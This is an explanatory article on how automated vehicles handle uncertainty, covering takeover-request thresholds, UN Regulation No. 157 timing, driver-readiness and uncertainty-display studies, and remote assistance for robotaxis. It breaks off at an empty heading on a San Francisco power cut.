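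A mismatch between a model's explanation and its path can be a useful warning even if the explanation does not control the path. A match is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can misread the scene, write a confident explanation and follow it exactly. In Yu and colleagues' sample, explanations were also least reliable where a car most needs to recognise that it is uncertain. For keeping a lane, 61 of 75 explanations were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 6 of 13 for searching for a gap, both of which a car has to do at the end of a merge lane.

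Neither team tested whether cautious wording, such as "the gap may be too small", predicts mistakes. It might not, because a language model can phrase the same decision in many ways. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a paraphrase can change how certain a message sounds.

Changes in the explanation may be more informative than its tone. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed the sensor input of an earlier Alpamayo model. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. A car could therefore run the model on slightly altered images and check whether the stated reason changes.

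## When should doubt become a request to take over?

When a level 3 car's system is uncertain about how to proceed, it can continue, request that the driver take over, or stop. An unnecessary request interrupts a driver who may be reading or watching a film, while a missed one can lead to a crash. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to fail, how serious each mistake would be and how much time remains.

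### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that the system will fail if it carries on, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. In the simplest case, a request that comes when it is needed always prevents the failure, at no cost. Asking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pM*. The car should ask if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

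Taylor and colleagues propose the same rule for deciding whether to keep a detected object. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1 per cent.

Drivers do not resolve every problem that a car hands to them. If they resolve only a share *s*, the threshold rises to *F* / (*F* + *sM*). When *M* is 99 times *F* and drivers succeed half the time, the threshold is about 2 per cent instead of 1. The car therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a request that comes too late to be much use, and braking becomes more attractive.

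Applying the rule requires a probability of failure, which a perception system's confidence score does not provide. Engineers have to estimate how often each level of doubt leads to a failure, with few failures to learn from.

One unnecessary request to take over is a nuisance, but frequent ones can change how drivers respond to later requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

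### Rare problems and false alarms

Suppose one second in 10,000 is critical, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. In 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are correct.

The threshold rule still justifies a request after such an alarm if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when a miss can kill somebody. But the detector would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. Drivers would soon respond more slowly or switch the system off, so the original estimates of how bad each error is would no longer apply.

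The following changes would each make the alarms more reliable:

| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 9% |
| Specificity of 99.99% | 49% |
| Use only where one second in 100 is critical | 49% |
| Two such detectors with independent errors must agree | 47% |

In the fourth row, a map or an online service reports roadworks on that stretch of road, which makes the same alarm much stronger evidence than on an ordinary motorway. The figure in the last row is optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, which they rarely are. Requiring both detectors to agree also lowers the sensitivity to 90 per cent.

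### Waiting to see whether the doubt lasts

Software that takes one reading per second can filter out brief alarms by requesting a takeover only after, for example, three alarms in a row. If the detector's errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from one second in 100 to one in a million, and the detector would still catch 86 per cent of problems that last three seconds.

But errors tend to persist from one second to the next. If a false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next second, the filter removes only about a third of the seconds of false alarm.

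Filtering also takes time. The third alarm comes two seconds after the first, and a car at 130 km/h covers 72 metres in that time. Averaging the readings adds a similar delay.

Engineers use separate thresholds for turning an alert on and off so that it doesn't flicker when the signal hovers around a single value. An alert might start when confidence falls below 0.5 and end only when it rises above 0.7. The gap keeps the alert on for longer after the road clears, but it doesn't delay the start.

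Separate thresholds suit a preliminary warning better than a formal takeover request. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a request ends only when the driver switches the system off, usually by taking over, or when the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, so a car that detects the lane lines again after two seconds cannot withdraw it. The regulation also requires a request as soon as the system detects an unplanned event, so any filtering has to be part of the detection.

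### Ten seconds at motorway speed

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Regulation No. 157 requires the sensors of a car approved for that speed to cover at least 150 metres ahead, including the lane markings. The next table compares the two distances at several speeds:

| Maximum speed | Distance in ten seconds | Minimum detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|
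| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 90 km/h | 250 m | 75 m | 3.0 s |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 110 m | 3.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 4.2 s |

The minimum range lets the car stop for an obstacle, but it is too short for a ten-second handover. If a car at 130 km/h first detects missing markings 150 metres ahead, it will reach them in about four seconds. Even if it brakes at 2 m/s², it will travel 261 metres in ten seconds. It therefore has to drive without the markings until the driver takes over, perhaps by following a map, the road edge or other traffic.

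A map can give much earlier warning of fixed features. *L3 ALKS* (Seymour, 2022) describes the original version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first level 3 system approved under the regulation. It worked at up to 60 km/h on mapped German motorways. Its limits included fixed features (tunnels, toll booths and traffic lights) as well as heavy rain, roadworks and emergency vehicles, which can appear at short notice.

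| Problem | Earliest source of warning | Time for a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Exit, tunnel, toll booth | Map | Usually ample |
| Roadworks, heavy rain | Online report, otherwise sensors | Ample if reported, otherwise seconds |
| Newly worn or covered markings | Camera | Seconds |
| Another car cutting in, a falling load | Sensors | Usually too short |

A car that cuts in can leave no time for a handover. Under the regulation's cut-in test, if the other car is 10 m/s slower and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time-to-collision is more than 1.18 seconds.

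For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres before a motorway exit. A forecast like that of Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues could be wrong by many seconds, so a car that relied on one would need a much larger margin.

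### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand over control, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation. If poor conditions shorten the sensors' range, the system has to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing over. The continuous self-check can confirm the sensors' range by verifying that they have detected at least one object at the full declared distance since the car started.

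Once a request begins, it follows a fixed sequence:

| Time | Required response |
|---|---|
| Start | A visual signal with a sound or a vibration; films and other activities on the car's own screens stop |
| After 4 s at the latest | A stronger warning, which must include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| After 10 s at the earliest | A minimal risk manoeuvre, if the driver has not taken over |
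| During the manoeuvre | Hazard lights and braking that normally stays within 4 m/s² |
| After the stop | The system switches off and stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car |

The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time before the car begins to stop by itself, and the car may reach the problem that caused the request sooner. In most takeover experiments, by contrast, the time budget ends when the car reaches an obstacle.

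The minimal risk manoeuvre should end where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, such as on the hard shoulder. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. If the car cannot leave its lane, it stops in that lane. If the lane markings are not visible, it follows a suitable path based on the road and the surrounding traffic.

The rules on takeover requests don't limit how many may be unnecessary. A manufacturer could therefore comply with them by making its system very cautious, even if drivers were then often asked to take over when they didn't need to.

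The newer UN rules, which cover automated driving systems in general, are not yet in force. The UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a reasoned safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. Negotiators were still amending its fallback requirements in the months before the June vote. A UN official quoted by CTV News expects it to enter into force in January 2027. As of December 2026, Regulation No. 157 therefore remains the UN's rule for level 3 lane keeping.

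### How long drivers need

Liang, Calvert and van Lint define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. The time budget must cover this interval and leave the driver enough time to deal with the problem.

In an earlier meta-analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. The average was shorter, at 1.14 seconds, in 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, presumably because many of those drivers were already watching the road.

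Averages are a poor guide to a safe time budget because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) also found that takeover times varied more in situations where the mean was longer. If takeover times followed a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a σ of 0.5, for example, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds to make a first input, and about one in 460 more than 10.

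Takeover time also depends on the time budget. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. A slower response can therefore mean that the driver used the extra time to look around. Heavier traffic also slowed takeovers in another experiment, where young drivers without a second task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

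The studies in the review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the studies tested different speeds and drivers, and partly because they measured success differently. For ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from the recommended budget and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

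One proposal is that results follow an inverted U as drivers get more time to take over. More time helps at first, but a very long budget brings little further safety and may make drivers less attentive. The curve is only qualitative, and nobody has yet established where it peaks for a particular driver and situation. Drivers' preferences also vary widely, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

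### What a fixed budget can show

To study the buffer more closely, Liang, Calvert and van Lint put 57 drivers in a simulator (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025). The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. It issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a crash blocking its lane, and the driver had to change lanes. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and different versions of the memory task.

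Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and lower satisfaction. Performance was best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds in total.

The result does not show that a 5-second buffer would be enough for everyone. Every driver had a budget of 7 seconds, so those with a 5-second buffer were the ones who had responded within 2 seconds. They may have done well because they were more alert or more skilled, in which case giving slower drivers extra time would not make them do as well.

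The team suggests adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict the takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Compared with the budgets drivers said they wanted, the average error was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed 7 seconds. No driver has tried the method, and the budget drops abruptly when the predicted time passes 3 seconds. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.40.

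Regulation No. 157 would limit how far such a method could adjust the timing of requests. At 90 km/h, the car already has to issue a request about 13 seconds before a planned event, which is more time than the adaptive rule would give any driver with a predicted time below 7.8 seconds. Adaptation could still help drivers with longer predicted times. For unplanned events, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the event, so it can lengthen the time budget only by slowing down.

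### Is the driver ready?

Regulation No. 157 requires a level 3 car to monitor its driver as well as the road. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and it must make a takeover request by the time the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

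These limits allow a long delay. If a driver falls asleep just after last showing signs of availability, 30 seconds can pass before the warning, another 15 before the request and 10 more before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only if the system can drive safely throughout.

A driver can also be available without being ready to drive, since somebody absorbed in a film still blinks and moves. The regulation therefore sets a stricter test for the handover. If a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors.

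Even this does not show that the driver understands the situation. Feng points out that looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates, so the first input is an incomplete measure of readiness. A driver who looks up when the car asks may only be complying with the request.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the Dutch simulator experiment, supports this distinction. It used 466 of the experiment's takeovers to test what predicts a good one. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze may therefore predict the speed of the driver's response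 better than its quality.

A system could estimate spare capacity from the traffic, the road and the driver's state. The 2026 review describes steering-wheel and pedal sensors, together with data on the driving situation, as widely validated for predicting takeover time, and gaze tracking and heart-rate monitors as still emerging. *From prediction to prevention* (2026) combines workload, driving style and current risk in a model for motorway-style ramps, using data from 44 simulator participants.

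The decision should take these estimates into account because they change *s*, the chance that a request will work. Even moderate doubt can justify asking an alert driver, but asking a sleeping driver may only cause delay. In that case, the car should already be slowing down.

Drivers who are watching the road respond much faster. For *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW had a safety driver in the passenger seat make the car drift towards the shoulder of a motorway in Arizona. The 18 drivers with usable recordings responded within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and faster when the car gave a warning. All regained control, although several crossed the lane marking first. The drift with a warning always came first, so practice cannot explain the faster response. At level 2, an attentive driver can thus correct a problem that the car misses,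 but a level 3 car cannot rely on the driver to do so.

### An early request, a late request or a stop

Suppose a car has some reason to expect a problem ahead and will know for certain only a few seconds before it arrives. An unnecessary request costs 1 unit, a stop on the motorway costs 50 and a failure costs 1,000. Drivers resolve 98 per cent of problems after an early request and 60 per cent after a late one. (All these values are invented.) The expected costs are:

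| Response | 5% chance of a problem | 1% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask early | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| Wait, then ask if the problem is real | 20 | 4 |
| Wait, then stop if the problem is real | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Stop at once | 50 | 50 |
| Carry on regardless | 50 | 10 |

An early request is best when the chance of a problem is above about 3 per cent. Below that, it is better to wait and let the car stop by itself if necessary. A late request is worse than either because it leaves the driver the least time to understand the problem.

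Waiting is sensible only if the car can confirm the problem in time and stop safely. This is realistic for a stationary vehicle within sensor range, but not for an obstacle that fog hides from the sensors. The penalty for stopping also varies. In a traffic jam at 20 km/h, stopping may be little more than an inconvenience. In a live lane at night, with lorries approaching from behind, the penalty could be several times the 50 units in the table, which would favour an earlier request.

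If the problem is already urgent, the car should act before handing over control. Regulation No. 157 allows the system to delay the handover during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of a collision has passed. Without this delay, a startled driver could grab the wheel and interrupt the braking.

When a problem is likely but still distant, a car can start with a milder alert and make a formal request only if the doubt remains. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred a 7-second interval between the stages, and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds. *When there is no rush to take over* applies the same idea to motorway exits, where the map gives drivers enough notice to prepare at their own pace.

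## Does it help to tell the driver that the system is unsure?

A takeover request comes only when the driver already has to act. The system's confidence often falls more gradually, for example as fog thickens, and several research teams have proposed showing this decline to the driver before a request becomes necessary. A driver who knows that confidence is falling can put down a phone, look at the road and start to work out what is wrong. The driver then spends less of the time budget finding out what is happening if a request follows, and has been interrupted for only a few seconds if none does.

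Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, use "reduced confidence" for performance that is below its best but still good enough for the system to stay on. Drivers who are notified at this stage should be especially vigilant, but do not yet need to take the wheel. Tijerina and colleagues consider the threshold essentially a policy decision about the advantages and disadvantages of keeping the automation on.

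Experiencing failures does not seem to be enough to keep drivers vigilant. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator experiment with level 3 automation in which drivers' trust fell immediately after a failure but later recovered fully. Drivers monitored the road more when the failure began, and less again as soon as it ended.

### Ways to show doubt

Researchers have tried several kinds of display:

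- Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a symbol, a schematic uncertain face that appeared behind the steering wheel in unclear situations.
- Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a graded display with seven bars, which disappear one by one as the automation becomes less reliable.
- Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, designed windscreen overlays that appear to lie on the road, with one for doubt about steering and another for doubt about speed.
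- Some displays show what the car has detected or the path it plans to take. They do not express doubt directly, but a driver may notice that a pedestrian has no box around them or that the path runs into an obstacle.

Kunze and colleagues asked 46 people to sort three versions of each overlay by urgency, to find out which visual features are easiest to understand. Colour gave the most consistent order, scoring 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for speed, where 1 is a perfect score. Changing the overlay's position scored only 0.57 for steering. The team had planned to ask about uncertainty, but people in pilot tests struggled with the concept. The result therefore shows that people recognise certain colours as urgent, but not whether they would take those colours to mean that the car is unsure.

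### A drive into fog

In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a graded display with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. Visibility varied with the fog, between about 1,000 and 91 metres. Only one of the two groups had the display. It showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened, and the screen flashed red at each increase.

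In the thickest fog, both groups received a takeover request 7 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle. The stopped vehicle was then about 219 metres away, more than twice as far as the drivers could see.

| Average after the request | With heartbeat display | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Minimum time-to-collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

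The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the other two were. Drivers with the display took over more safely and smoothly, but they did not clearly respond faster. Kunze and colleagues suggest that the search task kept both groups alert enough to react quickly.

The display probably helped mainly by getting drivers to look up at the road. Among drivers with the display, the share of time spent looking at the road was 22 percentage points higher in the last 40 seconds before the request than in the previous 40 seconds. The other group drove through the same fog and could have seen it through the windscreen, but their gaze did not change significantly.

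The heartbeat display also took up some of the drivers' attention, with 12 per cent of their viewing time spent on it before the request. They reported more effort than the other group and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear conditions. The two groups' ratings of frustration and other kinds of workload did not differ significantly.

Each driver took over only once, and all met the same conditions in the same order, with the most critical at or near the end. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a display can prepare drivers for a single event, but it does not show whether they would keep checking the display after months of uneventful driving. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work by Large and others in which people who monitored such a display for a long time missed changes in it.

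### More information or just more time?

*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis from Toronto, compared a continuous reliability display with an ordinary takeover warning. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. In the simulator, they used both systems while doing a task on a tablet. Each completed two drives without a display and two with one of the displays.

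The lane keeping failed in two ways. At a junction, the car followed the edge line into a turning lane instead of going straight. Drivers could anticipate this failure because Hopkins had taught them about this limit. On a straight road, the lane keeping failed for no visible reason.

The takeover warning was a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a beep, 6 seconds before the failure. The reliability display used Helldin's seven bars. It fell to level 5 at 26 seconds before the failure, level 4 at 20 seconds and level 3 at 14 seconds. At 6 seconds it fell to level 2, turned orange and gave the same beep. The table shows how many people took over before the failure began:

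| Failure and display | Without the display | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, takeover warning | 5% | 37% |
| Junction, reliability display | 18% | 94% |
| Straight road, takeover warning | 0% | 41% |
| Straight road, reliability display | 0% | 82% |

After adjustment for how each group drove without a display, drivers with the reliability display took over earlier than drivers with the warning, by 1.8 seconds at junctions and 2.2 seconds on straight roads. But the displays did not differ significantly in how soon drivers put their hands on the wheel, which most did between the beep and the failure. To switch off the lane keeping, drivers also had to turn the wheel by more than 5 degrees, and Hopkins suspects that some did not realise this.

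Drivers who took over sooner did not always drive better. At junctions, people with the reliability display turned the wheel through a range about 8.5 degrees smaller than those with the warning did, after the same adjustment. On straight roads, Hopkins found no significant difference in takeover quality. Drivers who looked up early could see why the car was about to fail at a junction, but not on a straight road.

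Hopkins says the comparison is unfair to the takeover warning. Every fall in displayed reliability was followed by a failure, so the display also worked as a much earlier warning. A plain message 26 seconds before the failure might have worked just as well. To find out whether showing degrees of reliability itself helps, researchers would have to give both groups the same notice and include times when reliability falls and then recovers.

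A gradual display also does not replace a clear request. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, from the German inspection company DEKRA, describes an experiment in which people took over significantly better when the car's instruction was clear. Even then, they needed 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel and be ready.

### Getting people to look up from a film

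A display can fail simply because the driver prefers to watch something else. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, showed short documentaries on a simulated windscreen display to 215 people during a 14-minute automated drive. They divided the participants into four groups:

- The first group had only the video.
- The second also had bars beside the video, which grew and changed from green through yellow to red as uncertainty increased.
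- For the third, the message "check environment" replaced the picture when uncertainty was high, while the sound continued.
- The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

The researchers had usable gaze recordings from 209 people. The last column of the table covers only periods of low or medium uncertainty, when the video was playing for everyone.

| Group | Total time looking at the video display | Time when nothing interrupted it |
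|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Both | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not reduce viewing, and the small increase was not statistically significant. However, the gaze recordings also showed that this group responded late to a pedestrian who seemed about to cross. Both groups with interruptions looked at the video significantly less than the first group, even while it was playing. After an interruption, they kept glancing at the road unprompted.

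This seems to contradict the fog experiment, where a visual display did draw people's eyes to the road. That experiment's heartbeat display flashed red when uncertainty rose, and people saw it while doing a dull search task in obviously worsening weather. Gerber's bars changed beside an entertaining film on an ordinary city trip. A driver could see the bars turn red and still choose to finish the scene, while an interruption removed that choice.

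The interruptions had few apparent drawbacks. All four groups gave the system similar usability scores, with medians of about 56 out of 100, and remembered the films about equally well. But the groups with interruptions were not significantly better or faster at spotting the roadside signs that the researchers had asked everyone to look for. Because the video was a transparent layer over the road scene, the eye tracker also could not distinguish watching the film from looking through it at the road. Gerber and colleagues did not measure takeovers, so the extra glances are promising but do not prove that people were ready to take over.

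In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) ran an online simulation with 60 people, varying the traffic and the driver's activity. When a preparatory alert came before the takeover request, participants felt better prepared, understood the reason for the request better and rated the amount of notice more highly. The alert also weakened the influence of trust, fatigue and stress. But it made switching tasks only modestly easier, and switching remained difficult when the other activity was very distracting. The evidence for these benefits is largely participants' own ratings, and someone who feels prepared at a computer may still steer badly in a car.

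### Why trust and workload can move either way

Showing uncertainty has raised trust in some experiments and lowered it in others. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts the uncertain face, which raised trust, with Helldin's bars, which lowered it even though drivers took over sooner. The face's human likeness may explain part of the difference. But Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat partly for its human quality, and it did not raise trust in clear conditions.

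A useful display should make drivers' trust rise and fall with the system's actual ability, rather than simply raise or lower it. This happened in the fog experiment, where only drivers with the display trusted the system less as visibility got worse.

In Hopkins's experiment, the warning and the reliability display each raised trust by 0.68 points at junctions, from averages of about 4.6 and 4.9. The system failed twice in every six-minute drive, but the displays announced every failure, so people could reasonably trust the car and its warnings together more than a car that failed without notice.

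The same difference in study design may explain the results on workload. Kunze's display made drivers report more effort, while Hopkins's displays lowered reported workload by 10 to 11 points in some conditions. Hopkins compared the displays with drives that had no warning, in which people had to notice each failure themselves. Kunze's comparison group still received a takeover request, so the display gave people one more thing to check. Neither trust nor workload differed significantly between Hopkins's two displays.

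### Notices that usually lead to nothing

Tijerina and colleagues tested what happens when notices of reduced confidence are often not followed by a failure. They put 34 volunteers in a moving simulator for a 32-minute motorway drive with 16 places where the system might lose track of the lane. They varied how many of the notices were followed by a real failure, whether the car would drift towards busy traffic or a wide shoulder, and whether the driver could see the reason.

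Drivers considered the notices useful and acceptable in all conditions, but their behaviour was less consistent. They took over before a drift least often when few notices led to a failure and the reason was hard to see. Some also responded later in these conditions. Fewer drivers responded late when every notice led to a failure. Tijerina and colleagues interpret this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to wait. The study had only about four drivers for each combination of its three two-level factors, so the pattern is more informative than the size of any one effect.

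Even perfectly calibrated notices can seem like false alarms. If one notice in five is followed by a failure, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 51 per cent chance that no failure will follow any of the first three. The driver may then wrongly conclude that the system overestimates the risk.

Giving a reason might help, because the driver could see that the doubt was justified. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* provides some indirect support. In this simulator study, an on-board assistant gave drivers information about takeover requests. When drivers had to ask for the information, they complied with fewer requests if it was 67 per cent accurate than if it was always accurate. When the assistant volunteered both what was happening and why, accuracy made no significant difference to compliance. Such explanations could keep drivers responsive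 after a few mistakes, but could also make them follow bad advice.

### When the system has not noticed the problem

A display of uncertainty cannot warn about an error that the system has not detected. Wang, He and colleagues studied such failures in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), using 48 drivers in a simulated level 2 car. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car never issued a takeover request.

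One group had no extra information, a second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the planned path as a green line, and a fourth saw both. During a failure, the box around the hazard could be missing or the green line could run through the hazard. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a scale where the average was 5.2. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered. The path had a larger effect on trust, raising it by 15.5 points alone and by 20.8 points with the boxes, where the overall average was 46.

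The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. They succeeded in 186 of the 218 events analysed, with an average of only 1.1 seconds to spare. Light and visibility mattered more. At night, drivers succeeded less often, took over 0.6 seconds later and reported lower awareness. They lost about 1.1 seconds when a hazard was hidden at first.

Wang and colleagues found that drivers who rated their own awareness higher were more likely to succeed, and their statistical model is consistent with the displays helping by raising awareness. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew the outcome, and avoiding a pedestrian may have made them feel they had been more aware. The experiment was also small. The team calculated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it could have missed a real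 benefit.

The increase in trust is a concern, because these drivers trusted a car more while it was making serious mistakes. A confident-looking display could do harm in the same way if it led drivers to relax. Suppose that a share *r*₀ of failures ends badly without a display. With one, the share is *r*₁ when the display has shown doubt and *r*₂ when it has wrongly shown confidence. If relaxed drivers make *r*₂ higher than *r*₀, the display reduces the total only if it detects a share of failures greater than

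(*r*₂ − *r*₀) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

With invented values of 10 per cent for *r*₀, 4 per cent for *r*₁ and 15 per cent for *r*₂, the display has to detect more than 45 per cent of failures. If *r*₂ is 20 per cent instead, it has to detect more than 62 per cent. For comparison, production lane displays seem to miss about half of the seconds in which the markings are hard to perceive.

It is unclear how much drivers relax when a display shows that the system is confident. In Helldin's study, drivers looked away from the road for longer when they had the bars. In the fog experiment, however, drivers with the display did less of the search task than drivers without it, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty.

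### From scripted doubt to a real car

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the car would appear unsure. Kunze and colleagues tied the heartbeat to the fog's density, and Hopkins timed the bars to count down to each failure. Gerber and colleagues averaged difficulty ratings from 18 experts who watched the drive. Some experts rated it from a machine's point of view, and others from that of a human driver or the road environment. None of these signals came from a driving system's own estimate of its reliability.

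The simulator results show that people can understand a well-timed signal, look up and sometimes take over more smoothly. The benefit is probably smaller in a real car, where the signal may come late, flicker or stay green during a failure. Simulator drivers also know that they cannot be hurt and that something will probably happen before the session ends.

Some limits are easier to predict than a neural network's mistakes. A lane-centring system may be unable to handle a bend if the sideways acceleration, *v*²/*r*, is too high, and a car with a map can calculate this before it reaches the bend. At 25 m/s on a bend with a radius of 250 metres, for example, it is 2.5 m/s². In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) proposed an indicator based on such information. They combined it with sounds and signals through the steering wheel, and tested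 it with 40 drivers over three weeks of simulator sessions that included sharp bends, fog, traffic jams and erased road markings.

The new display gave drivers a better understanding of the automation's limits than a basic visual display did, but they did not necessarily drive better when the automation switched off. Its effects on attention and trust also varied with the situation. Even if an indicator is accurate and familiar, the system may therefore need to do more than inform the driver, for example by slowing the car or interrupting a film.

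A more realistic experiment would connect the display to a working perception system and keep its misses and false alarms. The CARLA toolkit by Mihaylova and colleagues could be a starting point, because its display already uses a working lane detector's confidence.

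## What does a driverless vehicle do when it is unsure?

Level 4 robotaxis carry passengers in the back or drive empty, so nobody is in the driving seat to respond to a warning or takeover request. The software has to respond to its own uncertainty, sometimes with advice from a person in a remote office.

### The choices

Slowing down usually has the fewest drawbacks. Gentle braking gives the software more time to determine what is happening, such as whether an oncoming car will turn.

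Waiting works when the doubt will probably clear up by itself, for example when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. Replanning means choosing another lane or route, which is possible only if the software has identified which part of the road is the problem. Developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when the software is unsure, according to Fortune (2025). Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but much less so on a motorway or when hundreds of cars stop at once.

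The software can also request help from a person. This works for questions about what a scene means, such as whether a row of cones closes a lane, but it is far too slow to prevent a collision. If a helper took ten seconds to look at the images and answer, a car at 15 m/s would travel 150 metres, so the software has to handle emergencies without help.

### A remote request, from trigger to answer

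Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described its process in a 2024 blog post, *Fleet response*. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The software encounters a situation that it cannot resolve reliably and sends a question. Depending on the situation, the car keeps driving, slows down or waits.
2. A helper receives live camera images and a view of the scene as the software has interpreted it.
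3. The helper answers the question, marks a lane as closed or tells the car which lane to use. In the most complicated cases, the helper proposes a path.
4. The software checks the answer against its own sensor data, and can reject it.
5. The software drives the car along the path that it has chosen.

The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, so the car can still brake for a pedestrian if the connection fails. But a helper's answer can change what the car does next, so a wrong one can lead to a mistake. The software's check will catch an answer that would cause an obvious collision more easily than one based on a misreading of a police officer's signal.

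In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the steering and brakes from a distance. The law does not always separate the two clearly. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, explain that German and Swiss rules have a remote operator check the manoeuvres that a stopped vehicle proposes and accept one. In Germany, the operator must also suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one, and may have to switch off the driving system. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move the vehicle away if the system cannot.

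Operators publish little about staffing. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at the same moment.

### The San Francisco power cut

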